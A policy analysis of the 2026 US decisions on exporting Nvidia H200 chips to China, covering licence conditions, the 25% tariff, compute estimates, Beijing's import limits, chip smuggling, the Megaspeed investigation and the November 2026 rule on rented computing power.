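For the same money, Blackwell was less than twice as good at this work, although it could be up to five times as good on the tasks that suited it best. For training, a Chinese company could match an American Blackwell cluster by spending about 50% more on H200s. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used Hopper chips, the H200's generation. Although the H200 was old, it was not obsolete, but it will matter less as American companies replace their Hoppers.

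### What exporters had to promise

When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 to case-by-case review on 15 January 2026, it set conditions on performance, American supply, volume and laboratory testing. BIS also requires a number of promises about the customer:

- No military or intelligence organisation will use the chips, in person or remotely, and nobody will use them for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
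- The buyer checks the identity of its own customers, and the exporter gives BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places.
- The buyer protects the building that houses the chips.
- A buyer that rents out computing power won't transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone whom the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.

Alibaba rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of its models. Read literally, the last promise would stop it from publishing a model that it had trained on licensed H200s, since publication transfers the weights to everyone. BIS doesn't mention open-weight models in the rule, and nobody has tested whether the promise covers them.

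Enforcing any of this inside China would be difficult. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) notes that a buyer can easily pass chips to someone else once they have arrived, and that Chinese law obliges companies to help the armed forces and security services. Alibaba would have to screen its customers and report them to the US government even when the Communist Party didn't want it to. Private companies also do a lot of the army's AI work. CNAS cites a study of Chinese military procurement that found nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. CNAS suggests that BIS could require technology to verify the chips' location, but this would not show who is using them over the internet.

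### How the 25% payment works

Trump had announced that the government would receive 25% of the proceeds, but the BIS rule does not require a payment. He imposed it as an import tariff in a separate proclamation on 14 January. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. However, BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and the independent tests must take place there. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips and pay the tariff before sending them to China.

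The proclamation's tariff covers two narrow bands of chips, according to Pillsbury. One band covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 is in this band, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The other covers AMD's MI325X, a rival chip. Imports for American data centres, research and start-ups are exempt, so in practice the tariff applies to chips on their way to China.

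This design may avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes, but a court could still rule that the tariff is in effect an export tax. Pillsbury also points to an older customs procedure that lets importers bring in goods duty-free for testing if they re-export them within a set period.

### The case for keeping China dependent

Jensen Huang and David Sacks had also made the argument behind Lutnick's blunt remark about addiction. As in the Gulf, the idea was that customers who write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, tend to buy Nvidia again, so Washington could threaten to cut off their supply. In China, the sales would also deprive Huawei of revenue and of the bug reports that would help it improve. Huang, who stood to gain most from the sales, mainly emphasized the market itself. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that he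 told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving it up was "a disservice to our country".

The claim about software is well supported, partly because Chinese state media agree with it. Wang and Delach cite a July 2025 People's Daily interview warning that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers and calling for a Chinese alternative. Other Chinese outlets described how costly it is to switch. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) replies that developers do switch. Anthropic moved most of its work from Nvidia to Amazon and Google chips, and Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. CNAS reasons that if American companies could leave Nvidia without political pressure, Chinese companies under pressure from Beijing probably can too. But Anthropic and Google had plenty of good alternatives, while Chinese developers have Huawei's chips, on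 which DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run. Lock-in may therefore last longer in China than CNAS suggests, at least for training.

The claim about revenue is weaker. H200 sales take business from Huawei only if Huawei has chips left to sell, and it can't meet current demand. The Institute for Progress concludes that American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing Chinese ones. Even if Huawei's production grew, Beijing could protect Huawei's sales by telling government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to buy Chinese chips. Phillips-Robins thinks that taking Huawei's customers would work best alongside tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML. But the Netherlands has less reason to accept such limits, and the lost sales they bring, once Washington lets American companies sell advanced chips to China.

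The leverage is hardest to achieve, because threatening to cut off supplies gives the buyer a reason not to rely on them. Chinese companies had built systems around the H20 when Washington stopped its sale in April 2025. That December, a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily said that temporarily loosening the controls couldn't restore trust and that companies would still worry about interruptions. CNAS compares a chip to a generator, whose maker can't control the electricity it produces after the sale. For lasting influence, the US government would have to keep selling new chips, and Beijing would have to keep accepting them.

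Brookings finds a precedent in bank cards. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments in the early 2000s, although their networks were better than that of China UnionPay, the local company. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard processed its first domestic payment only in 2024. By then UnionPay had caught up. Advanced chips are harder to develop than a payment network, particularly for a country that can't buy the best machines for making them. Still, the example shows that Beijing will accept a worse product for years to build up its own supplier.

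China could also buy selectively. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report in The Information that officials would let companies have limited numbers of H200s to train models but wanted them to run those models on Chinese chips first. Nvidia would get the work that Huawei did badly, while Huawei kept the customers it needed to improve. Critics of the dependence argument had predicted that China would buy what it lacked in this way while it built its own industry.

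### How many chips would matter

Many opponents of the sales cared more about how many chips China could buy than about which ones. Phillips-Robins thought that several million H200s could change the balance, but that a few hundred thousand would help Chinese companies without threatening the American lead. On this view, some of that smaller number would only replace chips that China would otherwise have smuggled or rented abroad.

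The Institute for Progress estimated how much more of the AI compute produced in 2026 would go to the United States than to China. The estimate depends partly on whether American companies can use 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips process especially fast and Hopper chips don't support.

| Scenario | US lead with 8-bit numbers | US lead with 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No chip sales and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
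| Unlimited H200 sales | 4.0 to 1.3 times | 6.7 to 2.1 times |

The ranges in the lower row reflect different assumptions about how many chips China would buy and whether suppliers could make them without cutting production for American customers. A little arithmetic shows what they require. Let China's own production be 1 and the American supply 21. To reduce the lead to 4, China would have to import a little over four times what it makes:

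21 ÷ (1 + 4.25) = 4

To reduce it to 1.3, China would have to import about 15 times its own output, or somewhat less if those chips took production capacity from American orders. The lowest figures therefore apply only if sales are very large.

BIS's volume condition ruled out sales on that scale, but it still allowed a lot. The limit is half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers since the product's launch, measured in TPP. CNAS assumed that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, 85% of them in the United States:

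2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

AMD's chip brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. IFP later estimated up to a million chips, roughly four times what China could make in a year. In the calculation above, that many chips would cut the lead from 21 to about 4, the milder of its results for unlimited sales. By IFP's figures, the cap offered much less protection than it seemed to.

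The effect looks smaller if China can make more chips itself. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei in 2026 was the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia, a ratio of about 26. Another 850,000 H200s would halve it:

23 ÷ (0.88 + 0.85) ≈ 13

At the recent pace of progress, a developer that doubles its compute catches up by about three months. That is a substantial gain for companies that trail by three to seven months on most tests, although they would also use many of the chips to serve customers. The gain would fade if the sales stopped there, because CNAS notes that American compute has grown about threefold a year, which makes a fixed quantity of exports a shrinking share of the total. CNAS worried more about precedent, since chipmakers would use these sales to seek permission to sell Blackwell chips.

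It was also unclear whether Nvidia could honestly promise that exports wouldn't delay American orders. H200s and Blackwell chips use similar TSMC production lines and the same type of memory. TSMC's chief executive had said that capacity for its most advanced chips was about three times short of demand, and SK Hynix had sold all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2026. Selling H200s from stock wouldn't break the promise, but making more would compete with American orders for the same factories.

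### From licences to deliveries

Chinese customs officers told shipping agents in January 2026 that H200s could not enter the country. According to CNAS, officials also told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary", while reportedly discussing exemptions for universities and research. Beijing published no formal ban, so it could tighten or loosen the policy without an announcement. Early in the year it authorised Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy a combined 400,000 H200s, but they placed no firm orders at that point. According to Wang and Delach, officials also considered requiring each buyer to buy a quota of Chinese chips.

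The US government was slow too, with the State Department pressing for stricter conditions. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In March Huang told investors that Nvidia had received orders and restarted production.

By mid-May the Commerce Department had licensed about ten Chinese companies. The Next Web, relaying a Reuters report, put the limit at 75,000 chips each:

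10 × 75,000 = 750,000

Nvidia had still delivered none. Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing that month, hoping to get the chips released. Afterwards Trump said China hadn't bought any because it wanted to develop its own.

The first H200s arrived in the summer. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that Nvidia had shipped a "very small quantity", which he called trivial. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the Financial Times for this and for a higher licence limit of up to 100,000 chips per company. It added that Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them all.

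By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there. Judging by prices, mainland companies seem to have badly wanted them. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier.

Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. It didn't say how many chips this covered. In December 2025 Reuters had reported a price of about $27,000 per H200 for Chinese customers, which would make it roughly:

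$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

That is about 12% of what the ten licences allowed. The table sets it beside the other figures.

| Measure | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Maximum under the January rule, by CNAS's estimate | 850,000 |
| Ten licences of 75,000, fully used | 750,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Beijing's approvals for three companies, early 2026 | 400,000 |
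| Beijing's likely total approvals, reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October, at $27,000 each | about 89,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | about 20,000 |

These figures come from different reports and are not fully consistent. At the same price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales, so Nvidia or its distributors probably still owned most of them.

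### Nvidia's halt

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits could by themselves explain it, since Nvidia had little to gain from adding to the stock in Hong Kong. But BIS had issued new rules on rented computing power the day before, and Huang had resigned the previous week, partly over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling. The same day, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes its chair, Harvey Jones, on national security "making major changes in our marketplace".

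Huang was back in charge when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he defended Nvidia's sales as lawful and said the company had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. But he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which made it harder for him to argue that the government could trust Nvidia to choose its Chinese customers. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (CBS News, 2026) reports that some lawmakers accused Huang of lying about Nvidia's Chinese sales. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17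 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

### Competition more than safety

Both sides argued mainly about competition with China. BIS justified the January rule by the need to maintain American technological superiority, and Huang spoke of market share. The Institute for Progress wanted a large lead in compute so that American companies could train better models, serve more customers and speed up their own research. It made no argument about terrorists, accidents or loss of control. Zvi Mowshowitz often writes about AI's other dangers, but in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* he set them aside and based his case on America's advantage in compute.

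Opponents did raise one kind of misuse, by the Chinese state. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) treats the army's possible use of the chips as the central problem. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called for limits on AI development in general, then said that whatever people thought about regulation, nobody wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Scott telling the committee that there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". In an interview at Davos in January, Dario Amodei came closer to warning about the technology itself when he compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

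A case based on misuse by small groups would have been less clear-cut, because the sales would affect such groups mainly through the models that Chinese companies publish. More chips would let those companies train stronger models. But a company with enough H200s to serve all its customers, which Moonshot AI couldn't do, might prefer to keep its best model private and charge for it. BIS's condition on transferring weights could also have encouraged companies to keep models private. Nobody in the public debate seems to have worked out which effect would be larger.

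The administration also did not claim that selling chips would make either side more careful about safety. Someone worried about speeding up the race could have argued that the sales would reduce hostility, though they would also shrink the American lead. China's reaction gives little support to that argument. In January 2026, after Trump had approved the H200, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson still described American chip policy as coercive.

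### What Beijing's refusal did to the arguments

Beijing's limits weakened the argument for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology more than they weakened the argument about numbers. The dependence strategy works only if the Chinese government lets developers buy that technology, and officials in Beijing understood the strategy because its proponents had explained it on television. While companies waited for H200s, Alibaba released its own AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E. Brookings concludes that American companies have "exactly zero" share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of returning.

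That overstates the case, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the following months and Chinese companies have also ordered many weaker ones. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export controls, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter. These cards run Nvidia's software, so the orders suggest that Chinese developers still depend on it, as Huang and Lutnick said, and that they can use it without the H200.

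The same orders are awkward for people who want to limit China's total compute. A graphics card needs a licence only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. If each card were just below that limit, the order would be worth at most:

3,000,000 × 4,800 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 910,000 H100s

That would be more than the ten H200 licences combined. The true figure is probably lower. Graphics cards are also worse for training large models because they have slower memory and lack fast links between chips. But they can run trained models, and BIS's volume condition doesn't cover them.

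The large H200 sales that opponents feared haven't happened. The Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to buy more than 2 million chips within a year if nothing stopped them, according to Phillips-Robins. The companies may well have wanted that many, but opponents overestimated Beijing's willingness to let the chips in. This doesn't show that large sales would have been harmless. For most of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the American one to limit how many H200s reached China. If Beijing decided that its companies needed the compute more than Huawei needed the customers, it could let in the chips in Hong Kong, which alone equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

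This also gives critics of the controls some support. Washington's policy changes on the H20 gave Beijing a reason to distrust any later offer, so the controls may have reduced what the United States could gain by lifting them. But China wanted its own chip industry long before the H20, and a steadier American policy might have led to larger purchases without changing that aim.

### What is settled

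In early December 2026, the January policy and the 25% tariff were still in force, and Blackwell chips still could not be sold to China. No court had ruled on whether the tariff is a disguised export tax. If Nvidia declared its chips at their sale price, the tariff would have raised about $600 million from the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales.

It is less clear whether anyone will use the policy. Nvidia hasn't said whether or when it will resume shipments, and Beijing hasn't approved imports on a large scale. BIS can refuse new applications or revoke licences without changing the rule, and several bills in Congress would limit its freedom to approve applications. The administration hasn't said what will happen when Blackwell is as old as the H200 was in December 2025. If it approves sales of Blackwell and later chips on the same reasoning, China will always be able to buy chips about two years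 behind the best, as long as Beijing allows the imports.

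## Smuggling, rented computing power and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that can't buy AI chips under licence can still get computing power in two main ways. Smugglers bring chips into China through front companies and third countries, and data centres abroad rent out chips over the internet. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, licensing decisions like those on the H200 have governed only part of China's supply.

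In November 2026, BIS required licences for large rentals of computing power for the first time.

### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

In June 2025 Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and the two worked largely from press reports and other indirect evidence.

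SemiAnalysis published a much larger figure in November 2026. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, wrote that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for that market. The number of chips depends on their type. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, and Nvidia's newest chips use about 3.1:

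1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 3.1 ≈ 480,000 chips

1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.1 million chips

SemiAnalysis later published some of its evidence in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which compared trade statistics and found that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Most of that gap could arise without false paperwork, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears only in the Chinese figures. The figures also include ordinary servers, which need no licence.

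The prices are more suspicious. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues put the trade in question at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight AI chips, that would be:

$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips

Even at 3.1 kilowatts each, those chips would use less than half of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and private data that outsiders can't check.

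American prosecutors have proved much less. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $27,000 each, that is about 6,000 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. In that case a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total.

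| Source | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled into China in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median 140,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 0.5 to 1.1 million chips |
| Nanos and colleagues | Suspicious server trade in 2026 | About $11 billion or more |
| Super Micro case | Servers reportedly sent to one Bangkok company | About $2.5 billion |
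| Houston guilty pleas | Exports and attempted exports | At least $160 million, or about 6,000 chips |

The larger figures overlap, so they can't be added together, but the evidence strongly suggests that smuggling is not trivial. The median CNAS estimate of the number of chips smuggled to buyers in China in 2024 is higher than the number of licensed H200s Nvidia seems to have sold them in the quarter to October 2026.

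Smuggled chips may also have helped train or run leading open-weight models. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took the company's Malaysian business as collateral.

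The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarised in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, then one of its executives. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it also investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia.

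In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed's chips at the US government's request. According to Grunewald, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang said it had counted every one. The company hasn't published how many it found in those warehouses.

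On 8 November 2026 Nvidia's board opened an investigation into Jensen Huang, who had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of spying for China. He resigned four days later, but the board reinstated him on 23 November after concluding, with input from the US government, that his return posed no risk to national security.

On 1 December two House committees interviewed Huang in private for 11 hours. In his opening statement, he said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Both statements can be true,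 because other customers could have diverted chips.

Republicans on the committee were more interested in what Huang didn't know. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists facts he couldn't supply, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made and why it had stopped selling. Two days after the interview, he testified to the Senate Banking Committee and publicly acknowledged the smuggling for the first time, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

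Several of the claims in the affair remain unproven.

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies | Widely reported, and generally lawful at the time |
| Megaspeed smuggled chips into China | US officials suspect it; Megaspeed denies it |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials suspect it; Jensen Huang disputes it |
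| Nvidia broke export law | Nvidia denies it; a Justice Department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Huang |
| Smugglers have taken some Nvidia chips to China | Jensen Huang now accepts it |

The government's conduct matters as much for export policy as Nvidia's does. BIS can put a company on the Entity List, or send a supplier an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that sales to a particular customer need a licence. Nvidia says that BIS took neither step with Megaspeed, although BIS had been investigating the company since 2024. The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025.

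Officials may have delayed for diplomatic reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If Trump was right, officials put off enforcement because they feared the kind of retaliation that critics of the controls predict.

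### Why Chinese companies could rent chips abroad

US export law covers sending goods, software and technical information to another country. BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore rent computing power to customers who would have needed a licence to buy the chips.

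Under the headquarters test of November 2023, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could still buy the same chips and rent all of them to the Chinese company. There were a few exceptions, such as training models for military intelligence, which BIS covered in its warning of May 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the headquarters test still applied after the diffusion rule. It covered who receives the chips and did not mention renting. BIS also wrote that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the law did not have to stop using chips they already had.

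Even so, lawyers disagree about some older rentals. Morrison Foerster write that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions in the November 2026 rule about the legality of data centres that had already served Chinese companies. They are contestable partly because the 2023 requirement covers chips "for" an entity with a Chinese parent. If a company in Singapore buys servers with a Chinese customer's money and rents every one to that customer, a prosecutor could argue that the chips were for the customer. The company could reply that BIS had said since 2009 that renting was not an export. If a court accepted the prosecutor's reading, past deals that operators and their lawyers had thought safe could be found illegal.

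### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that BIS relied on a 2018 law to skip the usual advance notice and comment.

The main new requirement is that a company needs a licence to supply AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or a D:5 country. That is about 760 H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's newer B300 does about 3.5 times as many calculations, so the threshold would be about 220 B300s, or three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip systems.

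BIS wrote several provisions to make the limit harder to avoid:

- It counts linked sites together if they share work and data as a single system.
- The requirement also applies when an operator that bought its chips for other customers later starts to rent them to Chinese companies.
- It applies to controlled chips built into foreign products, however small their share of the product's value.

Operators that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so large rentals are not banned outright.

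Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see online, are exempt because BIS didn't think they posed the same threat. The exemption could matter a lot to a company like ByteDance, but it will be hard to police. The same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day, and the operator has to know which task they are being used for.

BIS also added a licence requirement for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the customer plans to do with them. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

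| Planned use of the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys them for its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes, since 2023 |
| A Malaysian company buys them for Malaysian customers | Yes, since November 2026 |
| An American company uses them in Malaysia for its own work | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| An American company buys 5,000 H100s for Malaysia to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, since November 2026 |
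| A Japanese company rents 500 H100s in Japan to Chinese companies | No, because this is below the threshold |

Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that an advanced chip from a designer without approval is a controlled AI chip, unless certain evidence shows otherwise. The new rule also gives designers from countries that need a licence fewer ways to provide that evidence, which makes it harder for a company to design its own AI chip in one country and have it made in another, as Huawei did with TSMC. In the same document, BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule.

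### The reasons for the rule

BIS argued that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models for China's armed forces and intelligence services. The uses it listed were weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, attacks on computer networks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. It called the new requirement a "logical extension" of the headquarters test, since a company that couldn't buy a chip in Malaysia could rent the same chip there. It chose the five countries because it thought the risk of diversion there was higher than normal.

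These are all reasons to worry about misuse by a state. The threshold fits that aim better than it fits misuse by small groups. If 760 H100s reach 30% of their rated speed, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 14 years:

10²⁶ ÷ (760 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 440 million seconds

Training a specialised biological model with 10²³ operations would take about five days. The rule also classifies customers only by where they or their parent companies have their headquarters, so a small group from a country without an arms embargo could rent the same chips without affecting the count.

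The government presented the rule partly as a move in a race. The rule uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout, because an executive order had changed the official wording. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

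In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes its own rules. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had just criticised the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, over Megaspeed. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described the Commerce Department as finishing the rule and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. It is unclear which officials made the main decisions, though the Megaspeed scandal probably affected the timing.

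### Objections and early effects

Cloud companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster advises them to address the threshold and how BIS adds sites together. An operator serving a few Chinese customers at each of 20 sites could be well below the limit at every site but far above it in total if the sites share a network. The firm suggests that some operators consider keeping computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest. That would raise costs, since cloud companies save money by moving work to whichever site has spare capacity.

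An operator must also find out whether each customer has a direct or indirect Chinese owner, which can be hard because a small company's parent may be several layers of ownership up. American cloud companies have staff for this work, but a new competitor in Indonesia may not.

The named countries also have grounds to object. Singapore had helped American agents inspect Megaspeed, and Malaysia has required a permit for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, yet both are now on the list. A Malaysian start-up needs permission from Washington for chips that Microsoft can install in the same city without a licence. This makes American companies the easiest source of computing power in all five countries, a smaller version of the concentration that critics saw in the diffusion rule.

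The first effects were commercial. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Chosun Biz, a Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans. Nvidia had also stopped its licensed H200 shipments to China that week.

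BIS has threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion. The threat could persuade governments to inspect data centres more often. It could also make them less willing to report problems, since reporting smugglers would give Washington evidence that their country is a diversion risk.

How much the rule hurts China depends on how many rentals end and what replaces them. Huawei can't replace the lost computing power quickly, but Chinese companies could turn to the H200s in Hong Kong if Beijing let the chips in, or to the weaker graphics cards that need no licence. BIS published the rule on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping, risking the diplomatic trouble that Trump thought Lutnick had tried to avoid.

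### Location checks and the bills in Congress

The dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips came down to people visiting warehouses and counting. A location check could answer the same question remotely, using the timed signals that Heim described when the diffusion rule came out. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so that another computer can't answer in its place. If a chip that should be in southern Malaysia were in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, the shortest possible round trip to a computer near its supposed location, at 200 kilometres per millisecond, would be:

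2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, so an honest operator might fail the check by accident. A smuggler couldn't pass it just by adding equipment to the network, because nothing can make the signal travel faster. The method depends on the secret key staying in the chip, and an attack like TEE.fail might extract it. The method also wouldn't detect a forbidden rental.

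In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software that would let customers monitor their chips, including their location. A mandatory location check would be more controversial. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. Location checks could therefore make legal chips harder to sell in China, even if they stopped all smuggling elsewhere.

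The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. It is one of four bills that would change how the controls work.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location | Introduced in May 2025; chip tracking was still a proposal in the Senate in November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export law to the remote use of controlled technology | Passed by the House in January 2026; not yet passed by the Senate |
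| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling to China and other embargoed countries | Passed by the Senate in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, then left out of the final law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block licences for AI chip sales to China and other adversaries | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026; congressional review was still a proposal in the Senate in November |

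The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. The hearings may have improved the bills' chances. According to Hendrix, Scott told the Senate committee that both parties were "of one mind" on the subject.

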